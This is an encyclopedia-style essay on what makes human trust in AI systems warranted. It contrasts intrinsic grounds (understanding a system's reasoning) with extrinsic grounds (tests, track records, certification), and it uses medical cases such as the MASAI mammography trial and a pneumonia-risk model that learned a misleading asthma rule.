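# Intrinsic and extrinsic grounds for warranted trust in AI systems

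## What warranted trust in an AI system means, and two ways to ground it

A person's trust in an AI system is warranted if they trust it because it can do what they rely on it to do, and if their trust would change if it could not. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what can give people such trust. Some look for an intrinsic ground, which is an understanding of how the system reaches its outputs. Others accept an extrinsic ground, which is evidence about how the system behaves, such as test results, a track record, or a certificate from an inspector. The disagreement matters in practice because many of the most capable systems are neural networks, whose inner workings even their developers only partly understand.

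Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) introduced this pair of terms in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* with the example of a doctor. One patient may trust a doctor who cites sound studies in support of a diagnosis. Another may trust a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses or who graduated from a medical school known for its strict examinations. The first patient's ground is intrinsic because it concerns the doctor's reasoning, while the second's is extrinsic because it concerns signs of how well that reasoning turns out. The first patient doesn't have to understand the studies, only to know that they are respectable and agree with what the doctor claims. So even this intrinsic ground depends a little on other people, who decide which studies deserve respect.

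Diagnostic tools divide in the same way. Some hospital doctors use a score called 2HELPS2B to estimate a patient's risk of seizure. They add up points for a short list of findings in a recording of the patient's brain waves, such as certain brief rhythmic discharges, plus one point for a history of seizures. A neurologist can see where every point came from and judge whether each item should count. Someone who trusts the score for that reason has an intrinsic ground.

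MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening, gives an example of extrinsic grounds for trust. Software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and it marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this arrangement or the standard reading by two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) compares the two groups' rates of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last. The news service HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. People could run this comparison and learn from it without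 knowing how the software computes a risk score. But the trial tested the software together with radiologists, so a hospital that let the software read mammograms alone could not rely on this result.

Many tools offer both grounds. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the seizure score on 670 recordings, so a doctor can look at how well it performed as well as its reasoning. But a score may offer only one ground, if it predicts badly even though all its items look sensible, or predicts well despite counting odd things.

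### Trust, reliance and warrant

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more. To rely on an event is to plan around its happening. People rely on alarm clocks, and when a clock fails, its owner is disappointed but has no cause to feel betrayed. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the possibility of betrayal. There is little consensus on what trust adds to reliance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*. Baier thought it was an expectation of good will, while Katherine Hawley thought it was the belief that the other person has a commitment to do the thing in question.

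Scholars disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system in this richer sense. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, observe that it would be inappropriate to demand an apology from a car that will not start, and they report that many philosophers take a similar view of algorithms. Jacovi and colleagues prefer the word "trust" because people do attribute intentions to AI models. That describes users' attitudes and does not settle whether a model can owe its users anything. Whichever word is used, a hospital that acts on a program's risk scores needs good reason to expect them to be accurate. The distinction matters more for the view that trust is properly placed in the people behind a system, since people can bear responsibilities that software cannot.

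Trust also involves vulnerability. A patient who acts on a wrong diagnosis may be harmed, and if nothing could go wrong, the patient would not need trust. Trust is also nearly always limited to particular tasks. People trust a physician to prescribe medicine, for example, but not to repair a car. Jacovi and colleagues use "contract" to mean the specific behaviour, stated or implied, that a person trusts a system to keep to.

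Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her. People also withhold trust from someone who deserves it, often out of prejudice.

"Warranted" trust can mean more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which may rest on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. Alemi's patients may have had justified trust that was not well-grounded, since a medical degree is ordinarily good evidence of competence and hers was false. For Jacovi and colleagues, trust in a system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in trustworthiness could change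 the trust. Applied to people, that standard would exclude trust based on a forged degree, which looks the same whatever its holder knows. It would also exclude trust in a good system for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Interpretability and explanation also belong to the intrinsic side. Interpretability is the set of methods for finding out what a model computes internally and describing it in terms people can follow. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output, and it is faithful if it describes the process that produced that output. If a doctor reaches a diagnosis on a hunch and then explains it with studies looked up afterwards, the explanation may be persuasive but it is not faithful, so the patient has less intrinsic ground for trust than it seems.

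### Opacity

An intrinsic ground requires that somebody can follow the process, and with computers people often cannot. The standard account of this problem comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know every "epistemically relevant" element of the process at that time. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A program may be opaque to a patient but clear to the engineer who wrote it, and one that is opaque to the engineer today may be clear after a month of study. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, concludes that no system is opaque in itself.

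Which elements are relevant depends on the process. In a mathematical proof, Humphreys notes, one reader may count a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to matter. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, define the relevant elements more exactly as the steps of the argument that justifies the result. In their version, a process is opaque to anyone who lacks access to all of those steps and cannot survey them. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers both definitions too narrow.

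Humphreys adds a stronger notion, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. His 2009 definition does not refer to a particular time, and more study would not help an agent with fixed abilities. He held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Large scientific collaborations also produce results that no single member understands as a whole, but there the members divide the work among themselves, whereas parts of a long computation are inaccessible to everyone.

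A complete record of the computation would not necessarily help. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Its user would have a huge amount of output and no obvious way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Neural networks raise a similar difficulty, which Humphreys later called representational opacity. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that the features a network uses to represent things need not match any concept people have a word for. A radiologist could have every number inside a network that reads mammograms and still not know what the numbers represent.

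It is less clear how much of this opacity is permanent. Zednik expects explainable AI, the field that develops explanations of AI outputs, to reduce what is impossible for people to know, but allows that some systems may stay opaque regardless. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits the medical cases. A doctor who knows which part of an image raised the risk score knows more than one who sees only the score, although Humphreys's definition puts both in the same position. Some opacity is also unrelated to complexity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) mentions restrictions on access to a model, which would include a company's decision to keep its code secret.

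None of this shows that people should distrust opaque systems. Philosophers of science have long asked whether the user of an instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. The answer depends partly on what makes any belief justified.

### Reasons the believer can reach, and facts about reliability

Internalists in the theory of knowledge hold that whether a belief is justified depends entirely on what is internal to the believer's perspective, which many of them understand as reasons the believer can reach by reflection. Externalists hold that it can also depend on facts outside that perspective, such as whether the believer's eyesight is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* illustrates the difference with two people who are exactly alike internally.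 Internalists conclude that the same beliefs are justified for both, and externalists deny that this follows.

Goldman (1979) set out process reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, in *What Is Justified Belief?* The theory holds that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. People can therefore have justified beliefs without knowing that they are justified. Goldman's example is someone who has forgotten the compelling evidence they once had for a belief. Justification also depends partly on luck on this theory. Beddor (2026) points out in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that vision would be unreliable in a world full of mirages, so two people with identical experiences could differ in whether their beliefs are justified.

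In 1980 Laurence BonJour, an internalist, replied with the case of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has such a power or that anyone could. Norman correctly comes to believe that the President is in New York City, but BonJour expected readers to find the belief unjustified. Some externalists answer that it is justified. Others add an internal condition to the reliability requirement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the dispute explains. A doctor who acts on an excellent diagnostic model that nobody has ever tested is in much the same position as Norman. If that doctor seems reckless, reliability alone does not make trust responsible, and somebody also needs evidence that the model is reliable.

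The same division exists over trust between people. Russell Hardin wrote as if a rational person estimates how trustworthy someone is and updates the estimate as evidence comes in. Baier thought the reasons for trusting are usually too many and too varied for that. Body language, for instance, may influence people without their noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of trust argues from common sense against a purely externalist account, since people whose trust exposes them to serious harm, as in medical decisions, should sometimes be able to defend that trust.

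The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic grounds is separate from the one between internalism and externalism. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether a believer must have access to the reason for a belief, while intrinsic and extrinsic grounds differ in whether the reason concerns a system's workings or its behaviour. A doctor who has read the MASAI results, for example, has an extrinsic ground that she can state and examine, as an internalist would want. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, also keep the two distinctions separate. They argue that people who act on a computer's results need accessible reasons to think the process reliable, and that certification is the most important source of such reasons for most users and for the public.

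### Three views and what divides them

One view is that trust in an AI system is warranted only if somebody can see how the system reasons and find the reasoning sound. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes this as the core assumption of explainable AI and disputes it, citing studies in which people's acceptance of AI decisions did not depend on whether the system was a black box. But those studies are about what leads people to accept AI, and acceptance can be unwarranted.

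A rival view is that proven reliability is enough to warrant trust. Its main version is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek built on Goldman's theory. On this account, a reliable algorithmic system can justify belief in its outputs even if no one can inspect how it works.

Other writers hold that people should place their trust in those who answer for a system, such as its developers, a hospital that uses it and the bodies that inspect it, rather than in the system itself. Consistent with this view, *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification on the grounds that the market cannot reliably distinguish trustworthy systems from those that only "perform responsibility".

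Experienced doctors cannot always say how they recognised a disease, so requiring software to explain itself may hold it to a stricter standard than people. If understanding is necessary for trust, it is still unsettled whether the patient must have it, or the doctor, or only a few specialists. Those who rely on tests need the system to behave as well in situations the tests did not include, such as images from a new type of scanner. For those who rely on explanations, the explanations must be true and of some use to the people who receive them. Systems that surpass human experts are the hardest cases for everyone, because people may be unable to follow the reasoning or tell whether the answer is right, and an inspector may be no better placed than the user.

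## Formal definitions of warranted trust

Each of the three views needs a way to tell warranted trust from trust that merely turns out well. Jacovi and colleagues offer a definition for this purpose, which later writers have adopted, altered and sometimes misread. They start from trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to B's actions. The purpose of such trust is to anticipate how others will behave. They then adapt each part to a person, H, who uses an AI model, M.

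### Risk and contracts

A person H can trust a model M only if H sees a risk, meaning that H thinks an undesirable outcome is possible but not certain. A loan officer who uses a program to score applicants runs such a risk, since a bad score may lead to a loan that the applicant never repays. The applicants run a different risk, since a wrong score could deny them credit they deserve. Someone who already knows the answer to a question risks nothing by asking a model, so Jacovi and colleagues think that experiments which ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust.

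H must also trust M to do a particular thing, called the contract. The idea goes back to Hawley's view of trust as believing that someone has a commitment and relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* presents her case of a person who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may count on the leftovers, but nobody promised any, so the colleague relies on this person without trusting them. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), Jonathan Tallant coined the term "contractual trust" for trusting someone to perform a certain action.

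Tallant also found a gap in Hawley's account. In one example, Ethel is going on holiday and her friend Alice promises to water her plants. Ethel declines the offer because another friend, Alistair, has had personal problems and could use the distraction. Ethel trusts Alice without relying on her. Tallant therefore allows that people can trust someone they do not rely on, provided they believe they could rely on that person. Jacovi and colleagues are stricter because they require H to accept vulnerability to what M does. A doctor who believes she could rely on a diagnostic program but has no occasion to use it trusts it by Tallant's standard but not by theirs.

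A larger change is that Jacovi and colleagues replace commitment with capability, defining M as trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. In Hawley's account, the commitment belongs to the person who is trusted. A bookshelf has no commitments, however well it holds books, and an AI model cannot undertake anything either. Jacovi and colleagues add that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer. The moral part of Hawley's account therefore moves from the thing people trust to the people who made it.

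Accuracy is only one possible contract. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI list requirements such as privacy, non-discrimination and resilience to attack, each of which could also be a contract. A person may trust a system to fulfil one contract but not another. Jacovi and colleagues quote a researcher, Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure that it would crash on long ones. Contracts also depend on context, because a model that classifies medical samples well may do badly on samples unlike those in its training data. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) calls the full set of contracts for a system its "trustworthiness profile". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) applies the idea to systems that the European Union's AI Act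 classes as high-risk, and includes response speed among the possible contracts.

### A model that is right half the time

Jacovi and colleagues use a deliberately poor model to show why people need to state the contract. The model sorts cases into two classes and is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Users have no reason to trust it to be correct on every case, but they may be able to trust it on some cases if its errors follow a pattern. The paper's example is credit scoring. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and that the two groups are the same size. Its overall accuracy is still 50%. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, a loan officer can follow the model on salaried applicants and ignore or even reverse its answers on the rest.

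They conclude that trust in a model's correctness requires the user to be able to tell when the model is right and when it is wrong, and is not really about the model's general performance. They also suggest that an explanation can make a model more trustworthy by revealing hidden signals.

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, object to this last step. A user's ability to judge when an algorithm is correct does not make the algorithm more accurate. At best it makes the user's decisions more accurate, which leaves it unclear whether the trust at issue is the officer's trust in the model or the public's trust in an officer who uses it. The objection seems right for the loan model, which gives the same outputs before and after the explanation. The model could already keep the narrower contract "be correct about salaried applicants", and the officer only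 learned this from the explanation. This answers the possible reply that the explanation changed the contract from "be correct" to the narrower one.

### Warrant as a causal relation

H's trust in M is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, Jacovi and colleagues ask whether someone could in theory change H's trust by altering M's capability to keep the contract.

Suppose a company with a large budget produces both an accurate model and a polished interface. Users who trust the model because the interface looks good will often be right, since the same budget paid for both. But their trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the company made the model worse and left the interface alone. Trust based on the model's performance is warranted because it would fall after that change. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence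 in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

A trustworthy model can therefore receive unwarranted trust. This need not harm anyone, because the model does what its users expect, but *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* explains why it is still a problem. A patient might trust an excellent physician only because the physician is a distant friend of the patient's sister-in-law, or trust an excellent medical program only because it is convenient. The patient is treated as well as one with better reasons would be, but someone who trusts without looking into trustworthiness is likely to do the same when the physician or program is bad.

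Distrust is likewise warranted if it results from M's inability to keep the contract, and unwarranted otherwise. Jacovi and colleagues do not regard distrust as a failure, since few systems can keep every contract that matters, and people who know where a system fails can still use it elsewhere.

Jacovi and colleagues restrict this definition to AI. They report that sociologists count trust between people as justified if the trusted person did not betray it. Capability and good intentions do not guarantee this, because a person with both may still catch a cold and miss an appointment. AI has no intentions of its own, and Jacovi and colleagues consider its capabilities well defined, so they think a stricter, causal definition suits it. As a result, their theory excludes trust in a developer, which they treat as trust between people, and they call the question of whether such trust is warranted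 ill-defined. Anyone who thinks trust should be placed in accountable people and institutions will need another definition of warranted trust.

### What each ground requires

H gains intrinsic trust when H understands the model's true reasoning process and that process matches H's prior view of good reasoning. The first condition excludes trust based on persuasive but unfaithful explanations. The second means that simplicity is not enough. A small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow, but a layperson who does not know how an expert should decide the matter cannot tell whether the questions are good ones. A modest prior view is often enough, such as knowing only that the number of commas in a text should not affect how a model classifies it.

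Neither condition requires H's view of good reasoning to be right. A doctor who wrongly believes that a symptom indicates a disease could fully understand a program that uses the symptom to diagnose it, agree with the program, and trust it. Jacovi and colleagues partly guard against this by treating a prior view as relevant only if it helps uphold the contract. Somebody then has to find out which views help, which in medicine usually takes evidence about outcomes. They also write that a model is "more trustworthy" when its observable reasoning matches the user's priors. This fits badly with their own definition, since a user's agreement does not change what a model can do.

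Extrinsic trust also has two conditions, and here the model's quality is one of them. The model must be trustworthy, and so must the evaluation scheme. An ideal scheme would be one that a model could pass only if it was capable of keeping the contract. Jacovi and colleagues describe three routes to such trust:

- **Expert proxy.** An expert examines the model's reasoning or behaviour, and non-experts trust the model on the strength of the expert's opinion. Whether the expert deserves trust is a question about people, and it is a further matter whether experts can stand in for everyone else.
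- **Post-deployment data.** People look at how the model does in actual use. These cases are realistic, but nobody controls which ones turn up, so they may say little about a particular contract.
- **Test sets.** Evaluators run the model on examples with known answers. Such examples rarely represent real use exactly, but evaluators can choose them to test one contract, for instance by comparing a model's performance on large groups of people of different races.

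Data of either kind supports trust only if the labels are correct, conditions stay much the same over time, and the measure used in the evaluation represents the contract. The last requirement is hard to meet for a contract such as fairness, which has several formal measures. Each captures a different part of what people mean by fairness, and no model can satisfy all of them.

### Is causal sensitivity enough?

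The causal test requires trust to change when capability changes, but not by any particular amount. Suppose a radiologist rates her trust in a program at 90 out of 100, and an engineer then degrades the program so that it finds 60% of tumours instead of 95%. If her rating falls to 89, her trust passes the test because it responded to the change in capability, but she is now in serious danger of relying on the program too much. Ferrario and Loi make the general point that if trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, a causal link between them does not justify any specific level of trust.

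The test also does not specify whether trust should rise or fall when a program improves. Imagine a doctor who judges a program by how often it agrees with her, and who is usually wrong about one rare disease. If its developers improve the program, it will disagree with her more, and she will trust it less. Her trust depends on the program's capability, but it moves in the wrong direction. In the experiment that Jacovi and colleagues propose, researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. They treat the amount of change as the level of warranted trust, so the experiment would not reveal whether trustworthiness "caused" the doctor's trust in the intended sense.

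In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022), who wrote the original definition with three others, does specify a direction. He writes that a good explanation method should lower trust if the model is less trustworthy than the user first believed. In one design he recommends, participants get to know two systems, one of which the researchers may have made worse by adding random noise. Participants then choose which system to rely on for a series of tasks before seeing its answers. If an explanation method works, people who receive the explanations should choose the better system more often. The design also records what people do, which matters because their choices often differ from the trust they report.

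The timing of the change also matters. Suppose a hospital trusts mammography software because of the MASAI trial. If the software had been worse, the trial would probably have gone worse, and the hospital would have trusted it less. But if the manufacturer released a faulty update tomorrow, the hospital's trust would stay the same until new evidence arrived. Its trust is therefore warranted only if the change is imagined as happening before the trial. Experiments have the same limit, since participants can respond only to changes they can notice. The definition would be more useful if it required trust to keep responding to changes while a system is in use. A single certificate would then be a weaker ground for trust than continued checks.

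Trust is calibrated if its level matches how trustworthy the system is. Excessive trust leads people to misuse a system, and insufficient trust leads them to neglect a good one. Some writers treat calibration as all that warrant requires. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) presents the definition of Jacovi and colleagues this way, a reading they invited by remarking that others call warranted trust "calibrated". *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) lists the causal definition beside one that requires only that users perceive a system's capabilities accurately. Miller's summary table labels all trust in a trustworthy system as warranted, although his text keeps the causal condition.

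Trust can be calibrated by luck, as when a user impressed by an interface happens to trust the model to exactly the right degree. If every company spent on interfaces in proportion to what it spent on models, people who judged models by their interfaces would be well calibrated across the whole market, but they would not notice if one company cut spending only on its model. A satisfactory definition therefore requires trustworthiness both to cause the trust and to set its level. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) comes close to this in its account of "trustworthiness cues", the signs by which people judge a system. A cue is warranted only if it leads users to a well-calibrated judgement of the quality it reflects, which researchers can check by altering that quality.

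Another way to treat the matter of degree is to examine how people form their opinions of a system. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) applies reliabilism to credences, or degrees of confidence. A person's confidence that a system is trustworthy is justified if it results from a reliable way of assessing systems. On this approach, the radiologist whose rating barely moved has a poor method of assessment, whatever her rating is.

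### Trust as readiness not to monitor

Ferrario and Loi define trust differently, as relying on a system with little or no monitoring, where monitoring means checking whether the system has done its task successfully. Durán and Pozzi classify this as an account without moral or emotional expectations, which is why it applies to machines as easily as to people. Ferrario and Loi distinguish three forms of trust. Simple trust is a disposition to rely on a system without monitoring it and without any belief about its trustworthiness. Reflective trust is such a belief without the disposition, and paradigmatic trust combines the two.

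The best kind of trust, according to Ferrario and Loi, is paradigmatic trust that is also justified and warranted. It requires that the user have good grounds for believing that the system is trustworthy, that the system's trustworthiness cause this belief, and that the belief cause the user to monitor less. A physician who has read excellent test results but stops checking only because the hospital leaves her no choice does not trust the system in this sense, because her belief is not what causes her to stop. Justification and warrant can also occur without each other, and according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), so can justified and well-grounded trust.

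Ferrario and Loi compare four physicians who differ in how they form beliefs about a medical AI and how much they check it. The first has used the AI many times, knows its typical errors, and has discussed how it works with the engineers, so he rarely checks it. The second believes it is useful only under supervision and checks it carefully. The third is an enthusiast who relies on colleagues' superficial recommendations and checks nothing. The fourth started the job a few days ago, has never used the AI, and checks everything. The first and third behave alike, but only the first has the trust that Ferrario and Loi recommend.

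They then argue that explanations mostly do not give a user reason to monitor less, since examining the explanation for a suspicious output is itself monitoring. Explanations may help developers find and repair faults, but someone must still test the repaired model, and the test results then justify trust in it. They also argue that it is a mistake to consider an explainable model tested on limited data more reliable than an unexplainable one that succeeded on a much larger and more varied set of cases.

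Ferrario and Loi do think explanations can support trust if the one who trusts is the patient rather than the physician. The patient trusts a pair made up of the AI and its user, which they call a dyad. In their example, a dermatologist and a program disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The program is more accurate on average than dermatologists with her level of experience, so she hesitates to overrule it. An explanation method then shows that the parts of the image that contributed most to the prediction lie far from the lesion, and she follows her own judgement. If explanations often help physicians catch errors in this way, they make the physician and program together more reliable, and the public can trust medical AI in use partly because it can rely on some physicians not to trust the AI completely.

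Much of this conclusion follows from the definition of trust. Jacovi and colleagues' definition allows people to keep checking, so the dermatologist could look at the highlighted areas, see that the program had focused on the lesion, and trust that answer more. The two accounts largely agree about what she should do but disagree about whether to call it trust. The claim about the pair is more substantial, but Ferrario and Loi reached it by reasoning, and they call for experiments on whether such pairs make fewer mistakes. Their argument also assumes that testing can establish a model's reliability, which is easier for skin images than for a system that carries out long and varied tasks.

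In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) later made reliance the primary concept and treated trust as a measure of how efficient appropriate reliance is. Trust is high when monitoring the system takes people little effort or when they are very confident in its reliability. Researchers can measure trust defined this way, but the definition departs from ordinary usage because it implies that anyone who relies on a system also trusts it to some degree, even if they check every output.

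### Internal and external trustworthiness

*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* applies the intrinsic-extrinsic distinction to trustworthiness itself. A system has internal trustworthiness if its reasoning is explainable and agrees with human reasoning. Rigorous evaluation and proper regulation support its external trustworthiness, which concerns its behaviour in a specific setting. The resulting classification is fuller than Miller's table because it includes people's reasons. A person can trust or distrust a system, the system may or may not be trustworthy, and the person's reason may be good or bad. Of the eight combinations, the paper accepts only two: trusting a trustworthy system for good reasons, and distrusting an untrustworthy one for good reasons.

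Some of the other combinations are easy to mistake for sound judgement. A program may recommend a treatment that agrees with medical guidelines for one patient, although it has failed external evaluation and would endanger others. The paper gives the example of Watson for Oncology, which suggested treatments that were too aggressive for some cancer patients. A user who trusted such a program because of one sensible recommendation would have too little evidence. Distrust can also rest on too little evidence. If a well-tested program makes one plainly dangerous recommendation, a physician is right to reject that recommendation but would usually be wrong to abandon the program.

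The classification is more useful than the distinction it is based on. If trustworthiness is the capability to keep a contract, then inspection and testing are two ways to assess the same property, and a program that is safe for only some patients cannot keep a contract to treat patients in general. But according to the paper, internal trustworthiness "presupposes successful communication", so the same program could be more trustworthy to a doctor who understands it than to a patient who does not, even if it treats them the same way. It is less confusing to say that the doctor has an intrinsic ground for trust that the patient lacks.

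### A theorem about accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, also separate what a system can do from what people believe about it. Their AI system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains. It is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it abstains. A group of people trusts it if everyone in the group assumes it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem to which a human has a provably correct solution. They use these definitions to prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

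The simplest version of the proof concerns a system, A, that examines computer programs and reports whether they always halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. We assume that A always finishes and gives the same output for the same program. We then write a program, G, that begins by running A on G's own code. If A reports that G halts, G goes into an endless loop. If A outputs anything else, G stops at once.

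An accurate A never outputs that G halts, because G would then run forever and A would be wrong. So A outputs something else, and G halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use these steps to prove that G halts, while A has to abstain. Someone who makes no assumption about A cannot complete the proof, because a faulty A might output that G halts and so make G run forever. The argument is adapted from Gödel's proof that formal systems of mathematics contain true statements they cannot prove, and Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it halts. For systems that are random or may never finish, Panigrahy and Sharan use a more elaborate program, which checks a written record of a run of A.

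They extend the result to checking whether programs ever enter states defined as harmful. Another version sets a time limit, T, and constructs a program that people can easily prove will not halt within T steps, although A would need nearly T steps to reach the answer. They also relax accuracy to a form of calibration, in which the probability that the system answers "halts" may differ from the program's actual probability of halting by up to 0.25. Even then, for any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains.

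The definitions limit what the result implies for real systems. A system is not human-level if it misses a single problem that people can solve, so one that correctly checked almost every program engineers ever wrote would still fall short. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case. Developers could train a new system to recognise G, but the same construction would then produce another program that the new system fails on. Panigrahy and Sharan also suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might encounter such self-referential problems in practice.

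Their notion of trust requires much less than the one Jacovi and colleagues define, since it involves no risk and no causal link. The theorem holds whether people assume accuracy because of a proof, because of tests, or for no good reason, so it cannot settle which grounds warrant trust. The human solution is also only as secure as the assumption that A is accurate. If tests made engineers 99% confident in that assumption, they could be at least that confident that G halts, but they would not have an unconditional proof.

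A second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could use the same argument to solve the problem that A cannot, so the theorem does not show that people reason better than machines. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose concluded from Gödel's work that people do reason better, but Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from that conclusion.

The theorem sets no relevant limit on most contracts. A program that estimates the risk of seizures does not have to solve every problem that a neurologist could, and a hospital can accept a known rate of error. The limit applies if a developer makes the much more ambitious promise that a system never errs and can solve every problem its customers can provably solve. That promise cannot be true once the customers assume that the system never errs.

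## The case that trust requires understanding how the system reasons

Jacovi and colleagues' definition allows warranted trust to rest on either intrinsic or extrinsic grounds. Those who hold that trust requires understanding how the system reasons deny that extrinsic grounds are enough by themselves, at least where mistakes have serious consequences. Their main reason is that people mostly need to trust a system in new situations, and tests and track records only describe past ones.

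### From behaviour to mechanism

Two systems can behave alike but work differently. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes researchers who noticed that their neural network was picking up the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of X-ray machine and was not part of the medical content. The word could still help a network predict illness if, say, hospitals used portable machines for patients too ill to move. A second network could give the same answers on the same images by detecting signs of disease in the lungs, and the two networks would then have identical records.

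Some mechanisms depend on circumstances that can change. If the hospital starts using portable machines for everybody, the word no longer indicates illness, and the first network fails while the second still works. The hospital could not have learned from the networks' shared record which one it had, but someone who knew what each network responded to could have predicted the failure. Behaviour alone therefore does not show which failures to expect, so on this view trust in new situations requires knowing the mechanism.

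Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes an unexpected failure in which Tesla's self-driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down in the middle of the highway. Buijsman writes that people generally discover such mistakes only through extensive testing, because they do not understand the systems well enough to anticipate them.

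Different mechanisms can produce the same finite set of results. Whether this matters depends on how much new cases differ from old ones, since either X-ray network would serve a hospital that never changed its equipment or its patients. A defender of track records can therefore propose judging a system by its record on similar cases. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, reply with the example of a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing patient. The relevantly similar cases depend on the patient's disease, which the doctor is still trying to identify. Duede (2022) also denies that past reliability alone can justify scientists in relying on deep learning models.

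The reply is most convincing for puzzling cases. A radiologist who reads routine mammograms already knows a lot about which earlier images resemble the next one.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known illustration, a project from the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a weight. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose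 logistic regression.

Another model in the project consisted of readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without such care, asthmatics are at much higher risk, and a hospital that followed the rule might have sent them home.

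Accuracy scores could not reveal the danger. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model scored better if it predicted that asthmatics would survive. The scores measured how well a model predicted deaths under existing care, but doctors needed to know who could safely go without that care.

The researchers knew several ways to fix how a network handled asthma, such as removing asthma from its inputs. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. For instance, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

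Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that people could inspect piece by piece. The model sums a baseline, contributions from single features, such as age or temperature, and contributions from a few pairs of features. If the total is *s*, the predicted probability of death is 1/(1 + e^−s). A doctor can view each contribution as a graph and redraw or delete any that looks wrong. The model had 56 such contributions and an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, which are much harder to inspect.

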